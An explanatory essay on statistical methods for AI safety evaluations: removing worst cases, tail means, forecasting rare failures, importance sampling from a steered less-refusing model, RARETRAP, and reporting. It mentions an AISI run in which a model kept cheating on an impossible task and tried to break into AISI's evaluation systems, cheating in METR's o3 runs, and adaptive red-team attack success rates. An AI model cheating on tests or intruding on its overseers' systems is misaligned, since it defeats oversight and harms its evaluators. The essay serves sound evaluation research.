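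The guideline also explains why the cautious choice depends on the claim. When researchers want to show that a drug works better than another treatment, they normally analyse nearly everyone who entered the trial, including people who stopped taking it. Including those people is cautious because it makes the drug look weaker. But when researchers want to show only that two treatments are about equally good, including them can make the treatments look more alike, so it is no longer cautious. Similarly, removing an AI model's worst cases is cautious only when the claim is that the model is dangerous.

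Machine learning also has a precedent for leaving out extremes. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding good results, often in video games. Researchers used to compare methods by their average score across a set of games, but one game in which a program scored many times higher than a person could dominate the average. Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, recommended the interquartile mean, which discards the lowest and highest quarters of runs and averages the rest. It varies less than the mean when there are few runs per game, and it uses more of the data than the median does.

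The interquartile mean would be useless for safety results. If a model fails in 3% of transcripts, all the failures are in the quarter that the method discards, so the interquartile mean is zero. It is also zero for every other failure rate up to 25%, and in the severity example. Agarwal and colleagues wanted to know which method usually learns better, and an enormous score in one game is little evidence of that. But an evaluator who wants to know whether an agent will ever destroy a customer's data needs the results that the interquartile mean discards. Even for games, Agarwal and colleagues recommended also showing the whole distribution of scores.

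### When exclusion is defensible

ICH E9 lists four conditions under which excluding patients who should never have entered a trial carries no risk of bias. Researchers must have measured the entry requirement before assigning treatments. They must be able to detect violations completely objectively, check all patients equally carefully, and exclude every patient they find in violation. With two additions, these rules work for AI evaluations.

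1. The reason for exclusion lies in the prompt or the environment as it was before the run began, so it would be there even if the model had behaved well.
2. People who don't know the outcome would agree that the fault is present.
3. Evaluators look equally hard for the fault in passes and failures, and in the results of every model they compare.
4. They exclude every case with the fault, including the clean ones.
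5. The fault makes the case irrelevant to what the failure rate is supposed to describe.
6. They publish the rate with and without the excluded cases, and describe any serious conduct in them.

These conditions don't apply to grading errors, because correcting a verdict doesn't require removing the case. If the grader wrongly flagged a harmless response, that response becomes a pass and stays in the total.

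Evaluators often notice a fault in a case only because a bad failure led them to examine it. They can still exclude the case, but first they have to search the remaining transcripts for the same fault. The people searching should not know which transcripts were failures. Drug trials have a similar step, called blind review, in which researchers settle problems with the data before they learn who received which treatment.

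AISI's test shows why the fourth and fifth conditions matter. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the challenge look impossible to solve within the intended limits. The prompt existed before the run and anyone can check its wording, so the first two conditions are easy to meet. Suppose, for illustration, that 40 of the 122 runs had this mistake and that six of the ten bad runs were among them. Excluding only those six would leave four bad runs in 116, or 3.4%. Excluding all 40 would leave four in 82, or 4.9%. The first rate is lower because it still counts the 34 good runs with the mistake as evidence of good behaviour.

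Whether the runs meet the fifth condition depends on what is being estimated. The faulty runs don't belong in an estimate of how agents behave when a task has a legitimate solution, but they do belong in an estimate of how agents behave in general, because people often give agents impossible tasks without realising it. The faulty prompts also don't explain every case, since AISI found that in some runs the agent went beyond the limits even though it had the instructions it needed.

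How much data evaluators exclude also matters. ICH E9 warns that having to exclude a substantial proportion of patients casts some doubt on the whole trial. By that standard, finding faults in 25 of τ-Bench Airline's 50 tasks would be a reason to rebuild the benchmark before relying on scores from the other 25.

A single run can involve both a faulty test and dangerous conduct by the model. In an account of cheating in its evaluations, AISI describes another hacking test that it had accidentally made impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. That run can't be used to measure how well the model hacks, so AISI would be right to leave it out of a capability score. It is valid evidence of what the model does when it can't succeed, but it is only one case.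 To measure how often models respond this way, AISI would have to set impossible tasks on purpose, in a sealed environment, and count the runs in which they do.

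## Estimating the worst cases instead of removing them

Removing the worst cases splits an average into two parts and reports only one of them. If the worst cases make up a share *α* of the data,

overall mean = (1 − *α*) × mean of the rest + *α* × tail mean.

The tail mean is the average over the worst cases, which finance calls conditional value at risk or expected shortfall. In the severity example, *α* was 0.1%, the tail mean was 1,000 and the other cases averaged 0.029. Evaluators can publish both averages along with *α*, but the tail mean is hard to measure well because it depends on very few cases.

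### Tail means for prompts

For the two hypothetical evaluations with 30 failures in 1,000 outputs, the worst 3% of prompts give these results.

| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate on the other 97 prompts | 2.8% | 0% |
| Tail mean (three worst prompts) | 10% | 100% |
| Overall failure rate | 3% | 3% |

The cases have to be prompts or larger units. In both evaluations, the worst 3% of outputs are all failures, so the tail mean over outputs is 100% for each.

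*SHARP* (2026), a method for measuring social harms in language models, uses the tail mean over the worst 5% of prompts as its main safety measure. The 95th percentile, the value that separates the worst 5% from the rest, is simpler but doesn't measure how bad those worst cases are. It is 0% in the concentrated evaluation, because 97 of the 100 prompts never fail, and 10% in the scattered one, so it makes the concentrated model look safer. The tail mean over the worst five prompts is 60% for the concentrated model and 10% for the scattered one.

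*SHARP* defines the tail mean as the average over all prompts at or above the 95th percentile, which can include too many prompts when results are tied. In the concentrated evaluation, the 95th percentile is 0%, so this formula would average all 100 prompts and return 3%. Averaging the worst five prompts directly avoids this problem.

A tail mean is also too high if evaluators use the same samples to select the worst prompts and to measure them. In the earlier simulation, where every prompt had a 3% elicitation probability, the tail mean would be about 20%. Evaluators therefore need fresh samples to measure the selected prompts here too.

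### The risk of at least one failure

For some harms, a developer cares less about the average than about whether the failure will happen at all. Suppose users send *n* prompts once each, and prompt *i* has elicitation probability *p*<sub>i</sub>. The probability of at least one failure is

1 − ∏<sub>i</sub> (1 − *p*<sub>i</sub>).

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines aggregate risk as the probability of at least one failure when each prompt in a set is run once. This risk can depend almost entirely on one prompt. If 999 prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of failure and one has a 20% chance, the aggregate risk is 20.1%. Without that one prompt it is 0.1%. Evaluators who ran all 1,000 prompts once would see no failures about 80% of the time, so they would probably not know there was a high-risk prompt to remove.

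The other 999 prompts matter more as use grows. In a million prompts with the same proportions, 1,000 would each have a 20% chance of failure, so at least one failure is practically certain. If the developer blocked all 1,000, the remaining prompts would still have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. Jones and colleagues also found in their experiments that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single prompt had a high elicitation probability.

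Blocking those prompts would still be worthwhile, because it would reduce the expected number of failures from about 201 to one. Aggregate risk is the better measure when a single failure would be a disaster, and the expected number is better when each failure adds to the total harm. For a large deployment, the aggregate risk is often so close to 100% that it can't be used to distinguish a bad model from a much worse one.

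### Forecasting beyond the evaluation

An evaluation of 1,000 prompts will usually miss a type of prompt that users send once in 100,000 times. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that events unseen during development are likely to become prominent in deployment because people use the models so much. Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, use the worst prompts in the evaluation to try to predict how bad the worst unseen prompts will be.

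1. Take *m* evaluation prompts from the same source as the deployment prompts and estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, *ψ* = −log(−log *p*), using natural logarithms.
3. Keep the ten highest scores. The highest represents the top 1/*m* of prompts, the second highest the top 2/*m*, and so on.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, log(share) = *aψ* + *b*, by ordinary least squares. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts reach higher scores.
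5. For a deployment of *n* prompts, find the score at which the line gives a share of 1/*n*. This is *ψ* = −(log *n* + *b*)/*a*.
6. Convert the score back to a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*ψ*)). This is the forecast for the worst prompt in the deployment.

The score in step 2 spreads out the probabilities so that a line can describe them. Elicitation probabilities of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 90% become scores of −1.93, −1.53, −0.83, 0.37 and 2.25. The forecast converts back to a probability between 0 and 1 however far the line extends.

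The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. For the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of cases above a given score falls in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues support their choice of the Gumbel by arguing that searching through more prompts is a little like training a model for longer, and that the logarithm of a model's training error tends to fall in a straight line as the logarithm of computing power rises. This makes the line plausible but doesn't prove that elicitation probabilities follow it.

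Evaluators can also use the same line to forecast the share of prompts whose elicitation probability will exceed a chosen level, such as 50%. To forecast the aggregate risk, they can run a simulation that draws ordinary prompts from the evaluation results and the most extreme ones from the line.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 requests. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 others, then compared the forecast with the actual worst case. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. For comparison, they also made forecasts with what they call the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to the scores of all the evaluation prompts.

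| Forecasts of the worst prompt | Line through the top ten | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The line's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but their average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. However, many of the probabilities were tiny, and the mean difference between forecast and actual probability was below two percentage points. Predicting one in a billion when the truth is one in a million is an error of a factor of 1,000, but it may not matter to a developer.

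Increasing the number of evaluation prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the line's average error from about 2.0 powers of ten to about 1.3, but barely changed the log-normal method's error. With 100 evaluation prompts and a deployment of 10,000, the two methods were about equally accurate, so the line has little advantage in a very small test.

The log-normal method was much worse at forecasting how many prompts would exceed a set level, with an average error between 3.3 and 4.0 powers of ten, compared with about 0.8 for the line. Its bell curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, and a small error in the middle of the curve becomes a large one at the edge. Developers who extrapolate from typical behaviour will therefore tend to underestimate the worst cases.

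Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a keyword in it, which takes a single calculation per prompt. A model that gave the same information in other words would have scored close to zero. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 requests and counted those that contained the keyword. The forecasts' average error was only 0.17 powers of ten, or a factor of 1.5. The probabilities in this test were probably larger than in the others, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would exceed 50% three times out of four.

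They also tested whether different developer instructions, such as telling the model to act as a health assistant, could make Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. When no instruction in the evaluation had raised the probability of such an answer above 50%, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the log-normal method. This is a modest advantage, and multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

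All the tests drew the evaluation and deployment prompts from the same source. Jones and colleagues point out that real attackers adapt to a model's responses and that users find new uses for the model. A forecast based on past requests can't account for either change.

### One prompt can determine the forecast

A line through ten points can depend heavily on one of them, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. In an invented evaluation of 1,000 prompts, the 11 highest elicitation probabilities are 20%, 1%, 0.8%, 0.6%, 0.5%, 0.4%, 0.35%, 0.3%, 0.25%, 0.22% and 0.2%. The table shows the forecast from the ten highest, and the forecast after removing one of them and adding the eleventh.

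| Prompt removed | Forecast for the worst of 10,000 | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 90% |
| The one at 20% | 4% | 10% |
| Any one of the other nine | 64–66% | 90–91% |

The prompt at 20% has a leverage of 0.95, so the line has to pass near it and the slope depends mostly on that prompt. If its elicitation probability were 10% instead of 20%, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would fall from 90% to 70%. Ten samples aren't enough to reliably distinguish 10% from 20%, so evaluators should run the highest-scoring prompts a few hundred more times before fitting the line.

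Removing the top prompt here shows how uncertain the forecast is, but the resulting forecast of 10% isn't credible, because the evaluators have already seen a prompt at 20% in a sample of only 1,000. For one occurrence in 1,000, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar prompts starts at 0.0025%. Even at that share, a deployment of 100,000 prompts would include two or three of them. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 should therefore be at least about 20%, but the evaluation can't establish how much higher.

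Fitting the line to 50 points would reduce the top point's leverage, but it would also include prompts outside the tail, where the straight line may not hold. The log-normal method goes furthest in this direction by using every prompt. One case hardly moves its estimate, but its forecasts were too low 72% of the time.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) works out when the problem is worst. Suppose a share *ε* of prompts belongs to a rare type on which the model behaves much worse than usual. An evaluation of *m* prompts will contain about *mε* of that type.

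If *mε* is around 1, the fitted line depends on how many rare prompts the evaluation happens to include. When one prompt in 1,000 is rare, about 37% of 1,000-prompt evaluations contain no rare prompts, 37% contain one and 26% contain more, so equally careful teams could easily get very different forecasts. If *mε* is much larger than the number of points in the fit, the line describes the rare type and becomes stable again. For the same type and a line through ten points, that would take far more than 10,000 evaluation prompts.

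If *mε* is far below 1, the evaluation probably contains no prompts of the rare type. Suppose this type makes up one prompt in 10,000, the evaluation has 1,000 prompts and the deployment has 100,000. There is then a 90% chance that the type is missing from the evaluation but appears in the deployment. The forecast can therefore be badly wrong even if the ten highest scores lie on a straight line and removing any of them doesn't change it.

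### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

The forecast needs an accurate elicitation probability for each prompt, which takes many samples to measure when failures are rare. If a prompt has a one-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, 500 samples will contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate such probabilities from 500 samples by drawing them from a different model.

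They first alter the original model so that it complies with harmful requests more often. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, identify a direction in that activity associated with refusing, and partly remove it. This technique is called activation steering and needs no further training. They then sample answers from the altered model and correct for the alteration with a standard statistical method called importance sampling. Each harmful answer *x* gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimate is

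*p̂* = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>i</sub> *h*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) × *P*<sub>original</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>)/*P*<sub>altered</sub>(*x*<sub>i</sub>),

where *k* is the number of samples and *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 of 500 samples from the altered model are harmful, and each is 2,000 times less likely under the original model. The estimate is then 100 × (1/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. Evaluators can calculate both probabilities exactly if they have the model's weights, by multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens, the word fragments that make up the answer.

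Too much steering makes the altered model's answers so unlike the original's that the weights vary wildly. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the two models' probabilities at each step, or use the altered model to write only the beginning of each answer and the original to write the rest. They choose the settings on a tenth of the prompts, then use those settings for every prompt.

The method was tested on five small open models with 313 harmful requests, none of which used a trick to get past the model's safeguards. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, but it used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for estimating how often models flattered users or made up facts, and its advantage was largest where the behaviour was rarest.

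The ordinary samples showed that a single answer misses many of the requests a model will sometimes comply with. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times. For Phi-4, a Microsoft model, the figures were 1.0% and 27.1%.

These larger figures are very sensitive to grader error. If a grader wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless answers on average, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a set of 10,000. Evaluators who count the prompts that fail at least once in thousands of samples should therefore read the flagged answers, especially when a prompt has only one.

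### When importance sampling gives the wrong answer

The altered model has to be able to produce every harmful answer the original could give, and it has to produce the important ones reasonably often. Blending guarantees only the first condition.

| | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Kind A | 0.01% | 20% |
| Kind B | 0.09% | 0.01% |

The true elicitation probability is 0.1%, most of it from kind B. But about 95% of the time, 500 samples from the altered model will contain no answers of kind B, and the estimate will be around 0.01%, a tenth of the true value. In most of the remaining cases, kind B appears once, with a weight of 9, and the estimate jumps to about 1.8%, 18 times the true value. Over many repetitions the estimates average out to the true probability, but almost none is close to it.

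Evaluators can catch the second error by removing the sample with the largest weight and recalculating, which would lower the estimate from 1.8% to 0.01%. In the other 95% of cases, they would find nothing wrong this way. A better safeguard is to repeat the estimate with a second altered model, made in a different way, and see whether the two estimates agree. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly move their computing budget to the half-finished answers that look most likely to become failures. Their method still relies on the model's internal activity to judge which answers those are.

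No one has independently confirmed the smallest estimates in the study by Angell and colleagues. For one request to Phi-4, they report a probability of about one in 200 billion. Nobody could check that with 10,000 ordinary samples. Even for a rate near one in 10,000, the check is weak, because one failure in 10,000 samples is compatible with any rate from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. It would be safer to read the smallest estimates as "too rare to measure" than as numbers that evaluators can compare.

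An accurate estimate for one prompt is also a poor guide to similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok 3, write 25 new versions of each request, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For a request about spreding hostility to foreigners, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst new version. In ordinary sampling, with 100 samples per request, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings. Some versions changed more than the wording, though. One left out the user's admission that the purpose was to trick a shop, which made the request look more innocent.

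Angell and colleagues then used estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst cases among the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But they appear to have split the 7,725 rewordings at random. If so, nearly every request had versions in both groups, and the test shows that the method can predict results for new wordings of known requests. Predicting results for new requests is harder, and testing that would require keeping all versions of a request in the same group, as with scenario families.

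The method requires the model's weights, so developers can use it on their own models, but outside evaluators can't use it on most commercial ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which describes another way to measure rare events, suggests feeding accurate estimates for individual prompts into the forecast by Jones and colleagues. These would replace the fixed sentences they relied on, but one extreme prompt could still determine the line.

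### RARETRAP

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a severe behaviour occurs across a population of prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, requires only sending prompts and reading responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models.

A probability across prompts is meaningful only if we specify how likely each prompt is. RARETRAP defines these likelihoods with a random generator. It draws 200 numbers from a bell curve and uses a fixed formula to turn them into 40 points in the space where a small language model, called the surrogate, represents its tokens. It then replaces each point with the nearest token and joins the 40 tokens into a prompt. Anyone with the same surrogate and formula can reproduce the same population of prompts. The generator isn't designed to produce sensible text, so the prompts are unlikely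 to resemble anything a user would type.

To find the rare severe responses without sending millions of prompts, RARETRAP uses a technique that engineers developed to estimate how often structures fail.

1. Send 1,000 random prompts and rank the responses by severity.
2. Keep the worst 100 and note the severity that separates them from the rest.
3. Make small random changes to the numbers behind those 100 prompts to create new prompts, and keep only those whose responses are at least that severe. Continue until there are 1,000 again, counting repeats.
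4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until at least a tenth of the responses reach the target severity.
5. Multiply the share that reach it by 0.1 for each round of selection.

One test estimated how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to a prompt. The severity levels were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and about a third of the last 1,000 responses reached 20,000. Multiplying that fraction by 0.1 for each of the three levels gives an estimate of 0.335 × 0.1³, or about one in 3,000. The test took 3,700 calls to the model, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one response that long.

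Eshra and colleagues applied RARETRAP to ten open models and two commercial ones. They measured overlong responses and extreme repetition, both of which waste computing power but do little other harm. In four comparisons with direct random sampling, the average of five RARETRAP runs was within the 95% confidence interval of the direct estimate. Eshra and colleagues make no claim about RARETRAP's accuracy for events much rarer than those.

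### How much depends on the choice of prompts

The estimates changed a great deal depending on the surrogate. For several models, the researchers compared prompts built from the tested model's own tokens with prompts built from the tokens of Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

| Model tested | Responses over 20,000 tokens, own tokens | Responses over 20,000 tokens, Qwen3-0.6B tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
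| Nemotron Nano 9B v2 | 54.5% | 0.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 30.5% | 1.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 1.9% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.3% | 0.4% |

Neither choice is wrong, because they define different populations of prompts. Eshra and colleagues describe the results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. They recommend using one surrogate when comparing models, but the size of the difference can still depend on which surrogate is used. With one surrogate, the extreme repetition rates of Nemotron 3.5 Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B were nearly equal, at 5.7% and 5.0%. With another, they were 0.6% and 0.09%, a sevenfold difference.

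The estimate also depends on settings that look like technical details. Increasing the prompt length for Qwen3-14B from 20 tokens to 80 lowered its estimated rate of overlong responses from about 1% to 0.09%. A developer who could choose the surrogate and the prompt length could report very different rates, so evaluators should choose both before testing and publish them with the result.

Researchers also need to state whether an estimate includes the model's safety filter. The one-in-3,000 estimate describes Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Anthropic's filter together, since the filter blocked 73% of the random prompts sent to the model. That share had fallen to about 30% by the last round, because a blocked prompt can't produce a long response and the search moved towards prompts that got through.

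RARETRAP also needs a severity score that rises gradually. Response length does this, since a response of 1,700 tokens is a step towards one of 20,000, but most safety tests record only whether the model failed. If 999 of 1,000 responses score zero, the method can't select a worst tenth. Something like this happened with Qwen3-14B under one setting, where the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two rounds, and the researchers report no estimate for that setting. A graded harm score could help if severe failures develop from milder ones. But if an agent normally behaves perfectly and deletes everything when it sees one particular file name, no series of slightly worse responses leads to that failure.

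Each round creates new prompts by altering those that survived the last one, so hundreds of severe responses in the final set may descend from two or three of the original random prompts. If one of those had been missing from the first 1,000, the estimate could have been much lower. Evaluators can trace each severe response back to its original prompt, remove all the descendants of one original prompt at a time and count how many severe responses are left. They should also repeat the whole procedure from new random prompts, since the spread between independent runs includes the chance variation in which prompts are drawn first.

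## Reweighting the cases and reporting the result

RARETRAP's estimates change with the choice of prompts, and so does an ordinary failure rate. A plain failure rate gives every prompt in the test the same weight, although users send some kinds of request far more often than others. If prompt *i* represents a share *q*<sub>i</sub> of all requests and has elicitation probability *p*<sub>i</sub>, the failure rate that users will experience is

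Σ<sub>i</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub> *p*<sub>i</sub>,

where the shares add up to 1. With 100 prompts, the plain rate sets every share to 1%. Removing a prompt sets its share to zero and raises the others slightly to compensate. Anyone who treats the result as a forecast is therefore claiming that users never send that kind of request.

In the concentrated evaluation, the model always fails on three of the 100 prompts. If it never fails on the other 97, the failure rate equals the share of requests that resemble those three. These are the results for a service that receives 10 million requests a day.

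| Share of requests like the three bad prompts | Failure rate | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|
| 3% (equal weights) | 3% | 300,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 0% (removal) | 0% | 0 |

A rate of 0.01% is far below 3% but still means 1,000 failures a day. That might be tolerable for rude replies but would be alarming for usable weapon instructions.

When the bad prompts make up a small share of requests, the other 97 prompts matter more. Even 970 fresh samples from them with no failures would leave an upper bound of about 0.3% on their failure rate, equivalent to as many as 30,000 failures a day. The figure of 1,000 therefore covers only the known weakness. Lowering the bound for ordinary requests to 0.01% would take about 30,000 outputs with no failures.

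### When the weights are uncertain

Developers can estimate the shares from their logs. If they read a random 20,000 requests and find two that resemble the bad prompts, the estimated share is 0.01%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.0012% to 0.036%. They should then report a range of roughly 120 to 3,600 failures a day from this weakness.

A new product has no logs. Evaluators can instead report the share at which the conclusion would change. If the bad prompts fail at rate *p*<sub>w</sub>, the others fail at rate *p*<sub>0</sub> and the decision threshold is *t*, that share is

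*q*\* = (*t* − *p*<sub>0</sub>)/(*p*<sub>w</sub> − *p*<sub>0</sub>).

In the concentrated evaluation, the overall failure rate reaches the 1% threshold when extreme prompts make up 1% of requests, or 0.7% if the other prompts fail 0.3% of the time. A hospital or bank that plans to use the model may have a good idea of whether its staff would send such requests that often, even if the developer doesn't.

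OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports failure rates weighted by real use. The company took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had GPT-5.6 Sol write a new final reply to each, and used an automatic grader to look for violations. It estimated that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break the harassment policy. On a separate set of deliberately difficult prompts about hate and harassment, the same model failed 1.8% of the time, about 200 times as often. The two categories don't match exactly, but most of the difference in failure rates probably comes from the choice of prompts.

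OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5 in the same way and comparing the results with that model's actual record. The simulated rates for disallowed content were typically off by a factor of 1.2, and by more in the rarest categories. The sample excluded conversations with images and conversations from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data. Grader error is a bigger concern at rates this low. A grader that wrongly flagged one clean reply in 20,000 would produce five false violations per 100,000, more than half of the harassment estimate.

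### Users who look for weak prompts

Past traffic doesn't reliably predict what people will send once they know where a model is weak. If someone posts one of the three bad prompts on a forum, its share of traffic could rise a hundredfold in a day. An attacker who already has the prompt can make the model fail every time by sending it.

Evaluators should report separate failure rates for ordinary users and attackers, because a single range from 0.01% to 100% would be useless. They should also report the overall rate for a mix of the two. If one request in 1,000 comes from an attacker using a known bad prompt, the overall rate is about 0.11%. At 10 million requests a day, that is about 11,000 failures, of which attackers cause about 10,000.

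Attackers can also keep trying. VentureBeat's *Anthropic vs OpenAI red teaming methods reveal different security priorities* reports that adaptive attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would have been 38% after ten attempts and over 99% after 100. The shortfall suggests that some targets were much harder to attack than others. Reporting only the 4.7% would greatly understate the risk from a persistent attacker, but extrapolating from it as if attempts were independent would overstate the risk.

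### Removing the safest cases

Removing the worst cases can only make the model look better, so evaluators should also run the test by removing the units that keep the failure rate down. For a fitted model, they only need to read the sorted list of influence scores from the other end. Broderick and colleagues report "NA" when no group is large enough to produce the change they are testing for, and evaluators should also report this result rather than omit it.

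When the failure rate is low, removing a few clean prompts barely changes it. In the concentrated evaluation, dropping three raises the rate from 3% to 3.1%. The test is more informative when units differ in size, because one large group of easy prompts can dilute the rate. In METR's runs of o3, for example, HCAST supplied nearly nine tenths of the runs, and leaving it out raises the cheating rate from 3.9% to 30%.

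### A model report

In a hypothetical example of what evaluators could publish, they test whether an agent deletes files its user told it to keep. Before the test, they decide that the agent will need a confirmation step before every deletion if its failure rate is above 1%, and that they will advise against release if the rate is above 5%.

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Test | 40 scenario families of five prompts, ten runs per prompt, 2,000 runs in total |
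| Fixed in advance | Thresholds of 1% and 5%; unit of removal: scenario family; order: most failures first |
| Full-data estimate | 44 failures, or 2.2% (95% interval 0.4% to 4.0%, clustered by family) |
| Removal curve | 2.2% with all families, then 1.4%, 0.95% and 0.8% after one, two and three removals; 0% after 15 |
| Removal count for the 1% threshold | 2 of 40 families |
| Comparison with chance | The worst two families have 26 failures; chance alone would give about 7 |
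| Opposite direction | Removing two clean families raises the rate to 2.3%; it takes 23 to exceed 5% |
| Family A: folders named "old" or "temp" | 16 failures in 50 runs; 140 in 500 fresh runs (28%); rewording makes no difference |
| Family B: two copies of one file | 10 failures in 50 runs; 60 in 500 fresh runs (12%), nearly all on one prompt, which rarely fails when reworded |
| Checks on grading and environment | People who had not seen the verdicts read all 44 failures and 400 random passes and found no errors; the tools and files worked |
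| Tail mean, worst 5% of families | 20% in 1,000 fresh runs |
| Other 38 families | 20 failures in 1,900 fresh runs (1.05%) |
| Weighted by expected use | 1.1% to 1.4%, if 0.5% to 2% of real tasks resemble families A and B |

The worst two families failed in 26% of their original runs but only 20% of the fresh ones, because they had ranked worst partly through bad luck. The failure rate on the other 38 families rose from 0.95% to 1.05%, which is above the 1% threshold. The new rate is based on only 20 failures, so we can't tell whether the true rate is above or below 1%.

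The weighted range has the same limitation, because it allows for uncertainty about how people will use the agent but not for sampling error. The weakness in family A is real and persists after rewording, and the results don't show that the agent is safe enough without the extra protection, so the evaluators should recommend the confirmation step. They have less reason to advise against release, since even the upper end of the full-data interval is below 5%. The 23 clean families needed to cross that threshold provide little evidence about situations that the test left out.

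A suitable headline would be: "The agent failed in 2.2% of test runs. Two of the 40 scenario families accounted for 26 of the 44 failures." *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends calling such a result an "observed rate" and reserving "probability" for calibrated estimates. Its checklist also includes documenting assumptions about deployment and adding an explicit safety margin when extrapolating. Both items apply here to the weighted range.

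The report should include a graph of the failures in each family. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) argues that showing the full distribution of results is generally more informative than a confidence interval or standard error. Here, the graph would show two tall bars, a few short ones and 25 families with no failures.

### How the procedure can mislead

Someone who chooses the unit of removal after seeing the data can make the same result look solid or flimsy. In the invented evaluation, bringing the rate below 1% requires removing 25 transcripts but only two families. A critic of the developer could say that 25 separate failures would have to be mistaken, while the developer could say that the finding depends on two scenarios. Converting the counts to percentages reverses the impression, because 25 transcripts are 1.25% of the runs and two families are 5%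 of all families. An evaluator could also merge families A and B into one "file management" family and report a removal count of one.

It is just as easy to stop removing families at a convenient point. After one removal the rate is 1.4%, so a critic can report that it stays above 1% "even without the worst family". The developer can remove one more and report 0.95%. Both statements are true, and showing the full curve keeps either from misleading readers.

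The most serious misuse is to report the reduced rate as the main result, such as "0.95% after excluding outliers". Readers would conclude that the model passed, but the reduced rate assumes that nobody will keep important files in a folder named "old". Even for the remaining families, the fresh runs do not show whether the true rate is below 1%.

A developer can get the same effect by adding easy prompts. Adding 241 of them, each run ten times without a failure, would bring the rate just below 1% and leave no exclusions to disclose. Removing the safest families would expose this if the new prompts formed a few large families. If the developer spread them over many small families, readers would have to look at the prompts themselves.

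A plan registered before testing prevents most of these tricks. Evaluators should also publish each prompt's family, number of runs and number of failures. Readers could then repeat the removal test with any unit or threshold and apply their own weights. The text of the prompts can stay secret if publishing it would help attackers, since the calculations only need a table that identifies each prompt by number.

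### What developers and evaluators report now

A search of system cards and evaluation guidance from 2025 and 2026 found no developer that had recalculated a safety failure rate without the worst prompts, though the search wasn't exhaustive and may have missed examples. METR's task-by-task counts for o3 come closest, because readers can use them to do the calculation themselves.

Developers sometimes report that failures cluster by topic. In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that the model gave a harmful response to 2.16% of requests that break the company's usage policy, compared with 0.73% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributed the difference almost entirely to requests about illegal and controlled substances, on which Mythos Preview failed more than 25% of the time and Opus 4.6 less than 5%.

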